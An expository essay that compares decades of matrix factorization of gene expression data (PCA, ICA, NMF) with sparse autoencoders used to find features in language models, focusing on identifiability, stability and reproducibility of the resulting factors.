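# What interpretability research can learn from decades of factorizing gene expression data

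## What do gene-expression factors and neural-network features have in common?

Matrix factorization approximates a large table of numbers by the product of two simpler tables. Biologists have applied it to gene expression data, which measure how active each gene is in a cell or a piece of tissue, since about 2000. The method yields a modest number of hidden components, or factors, which biologists interpret as processes such as cell division or an immune response. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, now do something very similar with the internal activity of language models. They call their factors features and interpret each one as a concept, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences.

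Biologists therefore have a head start of about twenty years on questions such as whether a second run would give the same factors and whether a factor's label means much. How far their answers apply to neural networks depends on how similar the two problems are. Both use the same equation, but the data and the ways of checking a result are quite different.

### The gene-expression table

To use a gene, a cell first copies it into messenger RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene indicates how active that gene is. Around 2000, laboratories measured this with microarrays, chips carrying thousands of spots to which dyed copies of the RNA stick. In the data behind Liebermeister's *Linear modes of gene expression determined by independent component analysis* (2002), one dye marks the sample of interest and another marks a reference sample. Each entry is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the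 first dye's brightness to the second's, so an entry of 1 means twice as much RNA as in the reference. In RNA sequencing, which came later, a machine reads short stretches of RNA and software counts how many came from each gene.

Either way, the result is a table, X, with one row per gene and one column per sample. A sample can be a tumour biopsy, a yeast culture at a given minute or, in single-cell sequencing, one cell. Early tables typically had thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples, according to *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization* (Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues, 2004).

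Two arguments make it plausible that a small number of shared processes lie behind thousands of rows of gene-expression data, though neither gives the number. *Enter the Matrix*, a review of factorization in biology by Stein-O'Brien, Arora and colleagues (2018), argues that energy and free molecules limit how many genes and pathways a cell can run at once, so only some of its processes are active at any time. When a process is more active in one sample than in another, the levels of all its genes change in proportion, so the data contain far fewer independent quantities than rows. Liebermeister reached a similar picture from gene regulation, supposing that a small number of "effective" regulators each act on a large set of genes.

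### One equation and three methods

Write the approximation as X ≈ DZ. The dictionary D has one column per factor, and the column lists how strongly the factor weighs on each gene. The table Z has one row per factor, and the row lists the factor's activity in each sample. For gene i in sample j, with k factors, the equation reads

x_ij ≈ d_i1 z_1j + d_i2 z_2j + … + d_ik z_kj

so the model treats a sample's expression profile as a weighted sum of k fixed profiles. Brunet and colleagues named those profiles metagenes. Other papers use other names, which can trip up a reader: in Alter, Brown and Botstein's *Singular value decomposition for genome-wide expression data processing and modeling* (2000), an "eigengene" is a row of Z, and the thing that resembles a metagene is an "eigenarray".

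A gene may have a large weight in several columns of D. Biologists want this because many genes take part in more than one process, and ordinary clustering puts each gene in only one group. Brunet and colleagues compared such genes to words with several meanings, since the same algorithm, run on text, had shown some ability to distinguish a word's meanings.

Many different pairs D and Z fit a given table equally well, so every method has to add its own requirement, which may not narrow the choice to one pair. Three methods dominate in genomics.

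Principal component analysis (PCA) picks a first factor that captures as much of the table's variance as possible, then a second that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on, with all factors at right angles to one another. Alter and colleagues applied it, under the name of singular value decomposition, to 5,981 yeast genes measured at 14 time points half an hour apart. The first factor accounted for more than 90% of the overall expression and hardly changed over time. They attributed it to a steady state mixed with experimental constants and removed it. This was the largest factor but the least interesting, and deciding to discard it took a biologist's judgement. After they also evened out the scale of the variation, the two largest factors each accounted for roughly 20% of the expression and followed a sine and a cosine over time, with a period of 390 minutes, about one round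 of cell division. They interpreted the pair as the cell cycle. An earlier study supported this interpretation, since 641 of the 784 genes it had classed as cell-cycle genes had more than a quarter of their normalized expression in those two factors.

Independent component analysis (ICA) drops the requirement that factors be at right angles and instead makes them as statistically independent as possible, so that knowing a gene's weight in one factor gives little information about its weight in another. It does this by finding directions along which the values are distributed as unlike a bell curve as possible, with most genes near zero and a few far out. Liebermeister ran ICA on 77 yeast samples and found 2,546 genes with an extreme weight on at least one factor, compared with about 40 expected from bell-shaped data. The leading factors matched phases of the cell cycle and the response to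 a mating pheromone. But their gene lists also contained many genes with unrelated functions, one factor looked like an artefact of a single sample, and the weaker factors generally had no obvious biological role.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every entry of D and Z to be zero or more. Factors can then only add and never cancel, which suits RNA counts. Lee and Seung introduced the modern form of the method in 1999 to break images into parts. Brunet and colleagues applied it to gene-expression data, including 38 bone marrow samples from leukaemia patients. Two factors separated the two main acute leukaemias, myelogenous and lymphoblastic, and a third split most of the lymphoblastic cases by whether they arose from T cells or B cells.

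The factors found in a dataset depend on the method used. Stein-O'Brien and colleagues ran PCA, ICA and NMF on the same data from 12 brain tissues from seven deceased donors, knowing which tissue and donor each sample came from. The first PCA factor was strongly positive in the cerebellum and strongly negative in the other tissues, while ICA and NMF each gave a factor that was large in the cerebellum and near zero elsewhere. PCA did not separate the donors. ICA put two donors into one factor with opposite signs, and NMF gave each donor a separate factor. In their review, Stein-O'Brien and colleagues call the three methods equally valid and say that they answer different questions. That is fair, but someone who saw only the ICA result, without the labels, might well have looked for a single process behind the opposite signs.

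### Neurons, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector, which may have a few thousand entries. The vectors of many tokens, placed side by side as columns, again form a table X, with activation coordinates in place of genes. In some layers, each coordinate is the output of one artificial neuron.

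Trying to interpret each row, or neuron, on its own mostly fails. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has coordinates. A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. These directions interfere with one another, so a strong value along one shows up faintly along others. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), superposition helps only when features are rarely active, because otherwise the interference cancels the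 benefit.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes. It cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were no more features than neurons. It also notes that the methods described next can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Finding such features therefore does not confirm the superposition hypothesis, even though it motivated the search for them.

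If the hypothesis is right, each activation vector x is a sum of a few columns of a large dictionary, x ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero. The search for such a D has been known since the 1990s as sparse dictionary learning, and neuroscientists first used it to break natural images into parts. The older algorithms solve a separate problem to find z for every single x, which is too slow for language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to predict z instead. It has two halves:

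z = f(Wx + b) (the encoder)

x̂ = Dz + c (the decoder)

The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix W, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a function f that, in the basic version, sets negative numbers to zero. This gives one activity per feature, and papers in the field call the whole list the token's code. The decoder multiplies the code by D and adds a constant vector c, which yields the reconstruction x̂. Each column of D is the decoder vector of one feature and plays the part of a metagene. Training adjusts W, D and the constants to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the tokens:

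‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute activities, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but the count changes only when an entry of z reaches zero, so its gradient can't guide training. With L1, the SAE could lower the penalty without switching any features off, by making all activities small and all decoder vectors long, so researchers usually fix each decoder vector at length one. The L1 penalty also grows with activity, so it reduces the values of features that are plainly present, an effect known as shrinkage.

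TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by leaving out the penalty. The encoder computes all the activities, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, k is usually between 32 and 150. Two popular variants relax this rule. BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

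SAEs became popular through papers published in 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer language model and, according to Anthropic's summary, split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. In 2024 researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, then leading models. Barez and colleagues (2026) describe SAEs as a standard tool for feature extraction but say that systematic failures undermine the claims made for them. The L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline for newer variants. Trained SAEs are available for Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models and for Meta's Llama 3.1, so researchers can study these models without training their own.

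Researchers have also made some use of the genomics methods on neural networks. Plain NMF does not suit activations, because they can be negative. Semi-NMF, a version that lets D take either sign, did about as well as SAEs in small tests by Shafran and colleagues that the survey cites. PCA did worse than most alternatives, including SAEs, at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output.

### What corresponds to what

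| Role | Gene expression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Row of X | Gene | Activation coordinate |
| Column of X | Sample or cell | Token |
| Column of D | Metagene | Decoder vector |
| Entry of Z | Activity of a factor in a sample | Activity of a feature on a token |
| Naming a factor | Enrichment test | Automated interpretation |
| Testing by intervention | Gene knockout | Feature ablation |

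The first four rows hold almost by definition. The last two are looser.

An enrichment test takes the genes with the largest weights in a metagene and counts how many belong to a known set, such as the genes of the cell cycle. It then computes how probable an overlap at least that large would be if the genes were drawn at random. The test is possible because the rows of X are named genes, and biologists already know what many of them do. Activation coordinates have no names or known functions, so nobody can read the few thousand numbers in a decoder vector, and interpretability researchers usually label a feature from Z instead. In automated interpretation, they collect the passages of text on which the feature is most active, have a language model describe what these have in common, and score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity. Biologists can use both D and Z.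 *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis* (Kairov, Cantini and colleagues, 2017) describes tests that relate a factor either to a gene set, through D, or to clinical notes such as tumour grade, through Z. When the two interpretations agree, they support each other, whereas an SAE feature labelled from its top passages has no such check.

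Interventions, by contrast, are easier in neural networks, because a researcher can remove exactly one factor. To ablate a feature, the researcher sets its activity to zero, rebuilds the activation vector without it and runs the rest of the network. A gene knockout disables only one gene, which is one row of X, so it is more like silencing a single neuron. A biologist who wants to switch off a whole factor must first guess which gene or drug controls it. If nothing happens, the problem may be the guess rather than the factor.

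### Where the two problems differ

Gene-expression factorizations compress the data into fewer factors than there are genes. Kairov and colleagues, for example, tried between 2 and 100 factors on tables with thousands of genes. SAEs are instead overcomplete, meaning that they have more factors than the data have coordinates. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses dictionaries 32 times as wide as the activation vector, or 73,728 features for the 2,304 coordinates of the small model Gemma-2-2B.

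Reproducing most of a table of 5,000 genes with five factors shows that the table has structure. With as many factors as coordinates, perfect reconstruction is trivial and shows nothing about the data, because each coordinate can have its own factor. An overcomplete dictionary also doesn't determine a unique set of activities for each sample. When D is tall and narrow and its columns are not redundant, least squares finds the one best-fitting z. With 73,728 columns spanning 2,304 dimensions, the exact solutions of Dz = x form a space of 73,728 − 2,304 = 71,424 dimensions, even if the dictionary is fixed and correct. Only the sparsity requirement and, in most SAEs, a ban on negative activities narrow down the solutions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 to 320 active features per token, so at the sparse end about one feature in 900 is active.

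The two fields also apply sparsity to different parts of the factorization. ICA, as Liebermeister used it, favours factors that put large weights on a few genes and almost none on the rest, which makes the columns of D roughly sparse. An SAE makes the columns of Z sparse and lets its decoder vectors have nonzero values in every coordinate. Liebermeister noted that, with many more samples than genes, one could transpose the data matrix and require the activities to be independent instead. Language-model data have that shape, with many more samples than dimensions. So when a biologist and an interpretability researcher both call their factors sparse, the biologist means that each process involves few genes, while the interpretability researcher means that each concept comes up rarely.

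SAEs also have far more training data than gene-expression factorizations. Every biological sample requires a biopsy or a culture. The 37 cancer datasets that Kairov and colleagues assembled contain 13,027 samples in all, which is a large collection for the field. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and more text is readily available. Small samples are therefore a much more plausible explanation for disagreement between factors in genomics than between SAE features. They could still explain disagreement about rare SAE features. A feature that appears once in ten million tokens appears only 50 times in that training run, which is about the number of samples Brunet's field had to work with.

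Gene-expression measurements are also noisy. Liebermeister complained of large measurement errors in microarrays, and Stein-O'Brien and colleagues explain that a zero in single-cell sequencing may mean that the gene was silent or that the machine missed it. Samples processed together also tend to resemble one another, and a factorization will pick that up. Activations have no measurement noise, because the same text run through the same network gives the same numbers, apart from rounding. So when a biologist's factors explain 60% of the variance, some of the missing 40% is error that no model should reproduce, whereas the variance an SAE leaves unexplained is something the network computed and the dictionary failed to capture.

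Researchers can also rerun a network as often as they like. According to Anthropic, they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. A donor's brain tissue can be measured only once. Living cells can be tested under new conditions, but each condition requires a new experiment with its own errors.

Biology has one large advantage, which may outweigh the others. Researchers can check a factor against databases of known processes and the genes involved in them, compiled from decades of experiments independent of the table the factor was fitted to. Stein-O'Brien and colleagues note that these curated gene sets often lack context and cannot describe genes of unknown function. But nothing comparable exists for a language model. Researchers can label text by topic or sentiment and see which features respond, but these labels reflect how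 people divide up the text, which may not match how the network does. Korznikov and colleagues call the lack of ground truth the critical difficulty in judging SAEs. Barez and colleagues add that a network may use concepts people have no word for, in which case any catalogue of human concepts would be incomplete.

### Stability, conservation and reproducibility

PCA gives the same factors every time, apart from their signs and some special cases. ICA, NMF and SAEs start from random numbers and can produce different factors on each run. Neither field has a list of true factors, so both rely heavily on agreement between analyses, and it matters a lot what differed between them. Kairov and colleagues distinguish three cases for ICA, and their terms also work for SAEs.

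Stability is agreement between runs that differ only in their random starts. One way to measure it is to run ICA 100 times with M factors, pool the 100 × M results, and group these into M clusters of similar factors. A cluster's stability index is the average absolute correlation among its members minus the average absolute correlation between its members and the factors outside it. The index is 1 when every run finds the same factor and no factor outside the cluster correlates with it. The equivalent for SAEs is to train with several random seeds and compare the decoder vectors, usually by cosine similarity.

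Conservation is the correlation between a factor and its match in another analysis of the same data that uses a different number of factors, for example 100 instead of 30. For SAEs, the equivalent is to change the dictionary width.

Reproducibility is the agreement between factors found separately in different datasets using the same settings. It is measured as the average correlation between matched factors. In the strict form of matching, two factors from different datasets match only if each is the other's closest counterpart.

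Other papers use these words loosely. Brunet and colleagues refer to reproducibility across random starts, and Barez and colleagues list differences between random seeds under "feature reproducibility"; both mean stability in the sense above. The distinction matters because a factor can do well on one measure and badly on another. If half the samples in a study went through a faulty machine, the fault produces a real pattern in that study's data. That pattern can appear in all 100 runs and still be absent from every other laboratory's data.

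Reproducibility is also the hardest of the three to carry over to networks. Biologists can correlate two metagenes from different hospitals because both are lists of weights on the same genes. Researchers can do the same with features from two SAEs trained on different text, as long as both were trained on the same layer of the same model. This doesn't work for features from two different language models, because coordinate 517 in one doesn't correspond to coordinate 517 in the other, and the vectors may not even have the same length. Researchers then have to use Z, by feeding both models the same text and checking whether two features are active on the same tokens.

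## When do the data determine the factors, and when does the method?

Two runs have no reason to agree unless there is one best answer for both of them to find, and the equation X ≈ DZ alone never has one. Take any square matrix Q that has an inverse, and put Q and its inverse between the two tables:

DZ = (DQ)(Q⁻¹Z)

DQ is a different dictionary and Q⁻¹Z is a different table of activities, but their product is still DZ, so the reconstruction error and the explained variance don't change. With k factors, Q has k² entries. Of these, k only stretch or shrink a factor without changing its mix of genes, while the other k² − k change the mix. That leaves 20 free numbers for five factors and 9,900 for a hundred.

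A factorization is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions together allow only one set of factors, apart from their order, signs and scales. The data alone are not enough, so identifiability depends on which assumptions the method makes.

### One table with two readings

Suppose that two genes have these levels in two samples:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 2 | 1 |
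| Gene B | 1 | 2 |

One exact factorization has the dictionary [1 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, and the activities [2 1; 1 2]. Each factor consists of a single gene, and both factors are active in both samples. Another exact factorization swaps the two tables, with [2 1; 1 2] as the dictionary and [1 0; 0 1] as the activities. Now each factor mixes both genes and is active in only one sample. (Setting Q = X turns the single-gene version into the mixed one.)

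A biologist would interpret the two factorizations differently. The single-gene factors look like two regulators, each controlling one gene and both active in every sample. The mixed factors look like two cell types, each with its own expression profile and each making up one entire sample. Both factorizations fit the data exactly. Every dictionary of the form [1 t; t 1] with t between 0 and ½ also fits exactly with non-negative activities, so requiring non-negative numbers still leaves a continuum of solutions.

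Requiring sparsity selects one of the two factorizations, but which one depends on whether the dictionary or the activities must be sparse. Both versions reconstruct the data perfectly, but the single-gene version has two zeros in the dictionary and none in the activities, and the mixed version has the reverse. A biologist who wants each process to involve few genes will get the two regulators. An SAE's L1 penalty applies to the activities and favors the two cell types, because with dictionary columns of length one, the activities add up to 6 for the single-gene factors and to 2√5, or about 4.5, for the mixed ones.

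PCA gives a different result from both versions. If we don't first subtract each gene's mean, it returns one factor in which both genes rise together, which accounts for 90% of the squared expression. The remaining 10% is in a second factor, in which one gene rises as the other falls.

### Orthogonality and independence

PCA removes the ambiguity by requiring the columns of D to be at right angles and the rows of Z to be uncorrelated. These requirements leave only the order and signs of the factors open, unless two factors have the same variance. In that case, rotating the two within their plane gives an equally good pair. The cell-cycle factors that Alter and colleagues found in yeast come close to this case, since they are a sine and a cosine of nearly equal size. Rotating them by 30 degrees gives two other waves, still a quarter of a cycle apart and nearly equal in size. The data determine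 the plane well, but the choice of which wave to call the first factor is close to arbitrary.

For almost any real table, then, PCA has a unique answer, but only because it requires the factors to be at right angles to each other. There is no biological reason to expect this. Two processes in a cell may share many genes, and then their true profiles are not at right angles. Stein-O'Brien and colleagues also warn that packing as much variation as possible into the first factors can mix several processes in one component.

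ICA relies on an assumption that could at least be true of the world. According to *Independent component analysis*, a review of the theory, the factors are identifiable if they are statistically independent, their distributions are not Gaussian (bell-shaped), and the matrix that mixes them is square and invertible. To see why the shape of the distributions matters, suppose the data have been rescaled so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance one. Any Q that preserves this is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If two independent sources each take all values between −1 and 1 equally often, their joint values fill a square, and its sides reveal the original axes even after it is rotated. Two Gaussian sources form a round cloud instead. *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* explains that rotating this cloud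 leaves the distribution unchanged, so no amount of data can reveal the axes.

ICA can still identify a single Gaussian source, because there is no other Gaussian source to rotate it with. *How Many Separable Sources?* shows that two or more Gaussian sources can be rotated among themselves without changing the non-Gaussian ones. So a single ICA run can contain some factors that the data determine and some that they don't. Some of Liebermeister's weaker yeast factors, which had no obvious biological role, may be undetermined for this reason, though he had too few samples to rule out noise.

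The independence assumption, as Liebermeister used it, fails if two processes share much of the same machinery. ICA will still return factors, and nothing in the output will indicate that the assumption was wrong.

The main obstacle to applying the classical theorem to neural networks is that it requires a square mixing matrix, with as many measured mixtures as sources. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network has more features than coordinates, so this theorem, the best guarantee available for the genomics methods, doesn't cover SAEs.

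### Non-negativity and the edges of the data

NMF also has an identifiability theory, with conditions that are easier to picture. Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* treats each sample as a point in the non-negative region, where every coordinate is zero or more. The non-negative combinations of the dictionary columns form a cone with its tip at the origin. Any such cone with one edge per factor gives a valid factorization if it contains all the samples and stays inside the non-negative region.

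With two genes, the cone is a wedge that must contain the samples (2, 1) and (1, 2). The narrowest wedge has sides through these two points and gives the mixed factors, while the widest has the axes as its sides and gives the single-gene factors. Any wedge between these two also works. Donoho and Stodden show that more than one cone always fits when every entry of X is strictly positive, because slightly shrinking the non-negative region then gives another cone that contains all the data.

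Samples in which a gene is silent help determine the factors. Suppose we add a third sample, (1, 0), in which gene B is silent. The mixed dictionary could reproduce it only with activities of ⅔ and −⅓, but non-negativity rules out the negative activity. If we also add (0, 1), only the single-gene factors remain possible.

Donoho and Stodden turn this into a theorem for images made of parts that can each take several positions. The factorization is unique if every part in every position has some pixel that is lit for it alone (separability) and the collection contains every combination of positions. They tested this on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. The standard NMF algorithm recovered all 16 limb positions but failed on the torso, which appears in every drawing. Faint pieces of torso appeared in several of the limb factors. This can happen because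 every drawing shows the left arm in exactly one of its four positions, so a factorization can include the torso in all four left-arm factors, instead of giving it a separate factor, and every drawing will still have one torso.

In gene expression, the counterpart of the private pixel is the marker gene, which is strongly active in one cell type and hardly at all in the others. In *Iterative Geometric Structure Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Scheme*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study tissue samples that pool the RNA of many cells, where the columns of D are the profiles of the cell types and Z holds their proportions. They argue that marker genes give the dictionary the spread that uniqueness requires, but that the proportions generally lack it. Patients' samples don't cover every combination of cell types. Two types may rise and fall together across all samples, or one may be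 nearly absent, and then Z has fewer independent rows than there are cell types. Li and colleagues therefore add artificial samples, mixed from single-cell data in well-spread proportions. This makes the factors better determined, but also dependent on single-cell data that may not match the tissue. They developed their latest method because accuracy drops significantly when the match is poor.

### Three methods on one set of brains

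Few real tables meet any of these conditions exactly, so the choice of method affects the factors. In the brain-tissue comparison by Stein-O'Brien and colleagues, only ICA and NMF found factors that distinguished the donors. The first two PCA factors, which picked out the cerebellum and the top of the spinal cord, explained 89.6% of the variation. An analyst who went by explained variance might well have stopped there and missed the differences between donors.

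ICA's donor factor, which has opposite signs for two donors, resembles the rising-and-falling factor that PCA gave for the two-gene table. If two donors differ in the same genes but in opposite directions, one signed factor can cover both. NMF doesn't allow negative numbers, so it needs two factors. Which version is better depends on the biology. Stein-O'Brien and colleagues suggest that ICA may be the better model when a process represses some genes and activates others, but with more mixing between processes.

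ICA and NMF each gave ten factors, including one for the cerebellum, but the correlation between the gene weights of the two cerebellum factors was −0.72. The sign is arbitrary, and a correlation of that size means that one set of weights accounts for only about half the variance of the other. Someone who took the top genes from each factor would get noticeably different lists.

The factors also depend on which samples are analyzed. A related method put all the brain regions into one factor when applied to every tissue in the collection these samples came from, but separated the regions when applied to the brain samples alone. Stephens (2026) observes in *The menagerie of matrix factorization methods* that analysts often use a single method even though different methods may give complementary insights.

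### The geometry built into an SAE

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAE variants differ in much the same way as PCA, ICA and NMF, even though SAEs can be seen as variants of a single method. The argument is about the region of activation space in which the encoder switches a feature on.

In a basic or JumpReLU SAE, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. It can respond to one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, the region where a feature is active depends on the other features and is a union of pyramids spreading out from a point. This shape suits concepts that differ in direction. But a TopK SAE always activates the same number of features, which suits concepts that all need the same number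 of dimensions.

These rules don't appear to hold for some concepts in real networks. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while truth or falsehood seems to need only one.

Hindupur and colleagues first tested flat boundaries on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. Some clusters lay far from the origin. Others lay nearer to it, and no straight line could separate them from the rest. Each feature was scored by F1, which is 1 when the feature is active on every point of a cluster and on no other point. The basic and JumpReLU SAEs reached 1 on an outlying cluster but at most 0.5 on one nearer the origin. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions ranging from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded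 the cluster's dimension, while the other designs activated more features for higher-dimensional clusters.

Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE, in which a feature's activity depends on the distance from a learned prototype. It reached an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the plane. It also had the cleanest features on a vision model and on a small language model trained on an artificial grammar. These results aren't very surprising, because a distance-based encoder is good at picking out round clusters, and the researchers acknowledge that SpaDE has its own built-in assumption. All the tests used concepts that exclude one another, whereas a token in a language model is supposed to have dozens of active features at once. The experiments show convincingly that the encoder limits what an SAE can find, but they provide little evidence about which encoder suits a language model.

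Nor can anyone choose the matching SAE in advance, because nobody knows the true geometry of concepts in a large model.

### When sparse activities are unique

SAEs rely on sparsity instead of a square mixing matrix. Let K be the number of features and s the number active on a token. Suppose first that the dictionary D is known and correct. A token's activities are then unique if no other code with at most s active features gives the same activation vector. This holds for every such code exactly when D satisfies the spark condition, meaning that Dz = Dz′ implies z = z′ whenever z and z′ each have at most s nonzero entries.

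The difference between two such codes has at most 2s nonzero entries, so the condition is equivalent to requiring that any 2s columns of D be linearly independent. For example, any two of the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 are independent, so codes with one active feature are unique. Codes with two are not, because (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two columns and √2 times the third. In general, the condition requires that 2s not exceed the number of coordinates. The SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues easily meet this minimal requirement, since 2s is at most 640 and the activation vectors have 2,304 coordinates.

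But the spark condition is all or nothing, and it assumes perfect reconstruction. Two columns with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are linearly independent and yet almost interchangeable. The restricted isometry property measures how far a dictionary is from this kind of trouble. It holds at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, so that small groups of columns behave almost as if they were at right angles. For the two similar columns, let z be 1 on one and −1 on the other. Then ‖z‖² is 2 but ‖Dz‖² is only 0.02, which forces δ up to 0.99. Moving activity from one feature to the other barely changes the reconstruction, so a small error is enough to hide the move.

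Nobody can check the property directly for a realistic SAE, because one with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time has about 10⁹⁶ groups of columns to test.

### When the dictionary is unique too

In practice the dictionary is unknown as well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem from the older literature on dictionary learning to this case. For any K and s, there is a set of

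s × C(K, s)²

codes with at most s active features each, where C(K, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of K, that pins down the dictionary. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce the resulting data exactly with s-sparse codes, they are the same up to order and scale, and so are their activities. An overcomplete dictionary can therefore be identifiable after all, and this is the main theoretical reason to hope that SAEs find something definite.

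For 16 features with three active, C(16, 3) is 560, so the theorem's sample count is 3 × 560² = 940,800. Far fewer samples can be enough. In a synthetic test of this size with eight coordinates, Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly from 50,000 samples, about a nineteenth of that number. The theorem also guarantees only that some well-chosen set of 940,800 samples works, so an ordinary dataset of the same size might not. It is of no practical use at the scale of Korznikov's SAEs, which have 73,728 features with 80 active. The formula gives about 10⁵⁴³ samples for them, and they were trained on 500 million tokens.

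Song and colleagues argue that training pushes a TopK SAE towards the theorem's conditions anyway. The top-k step enforces sparsity, and minimizing the loss reduces the reconstruction error. For the spark condition, they rely on what they call the round-trip property: decoding a code and encoding the result returns the same code. If this holds for every s-sparse code, two such codes with the same reconstruction must be equal, because the encoder returns only one code for each vector.

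The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the round trip works for every code. Perfect reconstruction would ensure this only for codes the encoder produces, and training never tests the vast majority of possible combinations. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct perfectly. The theorem takes the true number of features as given, but no one knows that number. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many features as the synthetic data had, each true feature had several good candidates, and separate runs learned different ones.

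### A stable dictionary with unstable activities

Even if every run found the same dictionary, two runs might still assign different active features to the same token. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that this can happen, using a construction that is in effect the two-gene table. Combining both readings of the table in one dictionary gives the columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The point (3, 3) is 3 times the first column plus 3 times the second. It is also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Both codes are exact and use two features, but they have no feature in common. One encoder can always use the first pair and another the second, with the same dictionary and the same error.

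This is consistent with the theorem Song and colleagues use, because four columns in a plane violate its spark condition for s = 2. But it means that comparing decoder vectors, the usual check on SAEs, can miss half the problem.

To get uniqueness back, Nelson and colleagues relax the restricted isometry property. They require it only for groups of features that occur in the data, namely the features active on one token together with those active on another. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. They also assume that the reconstruction error is small, that activities vary enough, and that features occur in enough different combinations. Under these conditions two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activities, and the remaining differences vanish as the error goes to zero. (They had to strengthen the assumption about variation after the paper's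 acceptance, when translating the proof into the proof checker Lean exposed a gap.)

The idea of the proof is geometric. All tokens with the same s active features lie near one s-dimensional flat patch. If two SAEs both reconstruct those tokens well, each patch of one must nearly coincide with a patch of the other. Two patches that share only feature i meet in a line, which is the direction of feature i. The matching patches in the other SAE must meet in nearly the same line, so the other SAE has that feature too.

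For activation vectors of length one with 40 active features, the theorem's proof allows an error of at most about 1/150, even with an ideal dictionary. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on the language model Pythia-160M have squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18, or a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover any of these SAEs, though the theorem suggests what might help.

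They tried three changes to a TopK SAE, adding each to the ones before it. The first lets activities be negative, so the dictionary no longer needs separate features for a direction and its opposite. The second adds a penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition, and they call the result an identifiable SAE, or iSAE. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the activities over five steps. In the table, dictionary agreement is the average cosine similarity of matched features from two runs. Overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

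| SAE on Pythia-160M | Squared error | Dictionary agreement | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative activities | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With isometry penalty (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

In the TopK row, the dictionaries look fairly similar, but an overlap of 0.398 means that only about 23 of the 40 active features match on a typical token. Allowing negative activities is a small change, but it raises this to about 31. Adding the isometry penalty, which the theory motivates most directly, then reverses some of that gain, although it did raise the overlap on a vision model. The five-step encoder made the activities almost perfectly stable on the simpler synthetic data, but here it has the best reconstruction and the lowest overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training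 gets stuck in different solutions. Another possibility is that real activations aren't sums of a few fixed directions, in which case no training procedure would find a unique answer.

### Features that always occur together

The patches also make it clear why some features are beyond the reach of any of these methods. Suppose that features i and j are never active apart. Every patch that contains the direction of i then also contains the direction of j, so two patches can never meet in the line of i alone. At best they meet in the plane that i and j span. The data determine this plane, but many pairs of directions within it reproduce every token equally well. If the two activities also keep a fixed ratio, say z_j = 2z_i, even the plane is gone:

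d_i z_i + d_j z_j = (d_i + 2d_j) z_i

A single column can now replace two, and a sparse method will use that one. The torso in the stick-figure drawings and the cell types that rise and fall together are examples of the same problem.

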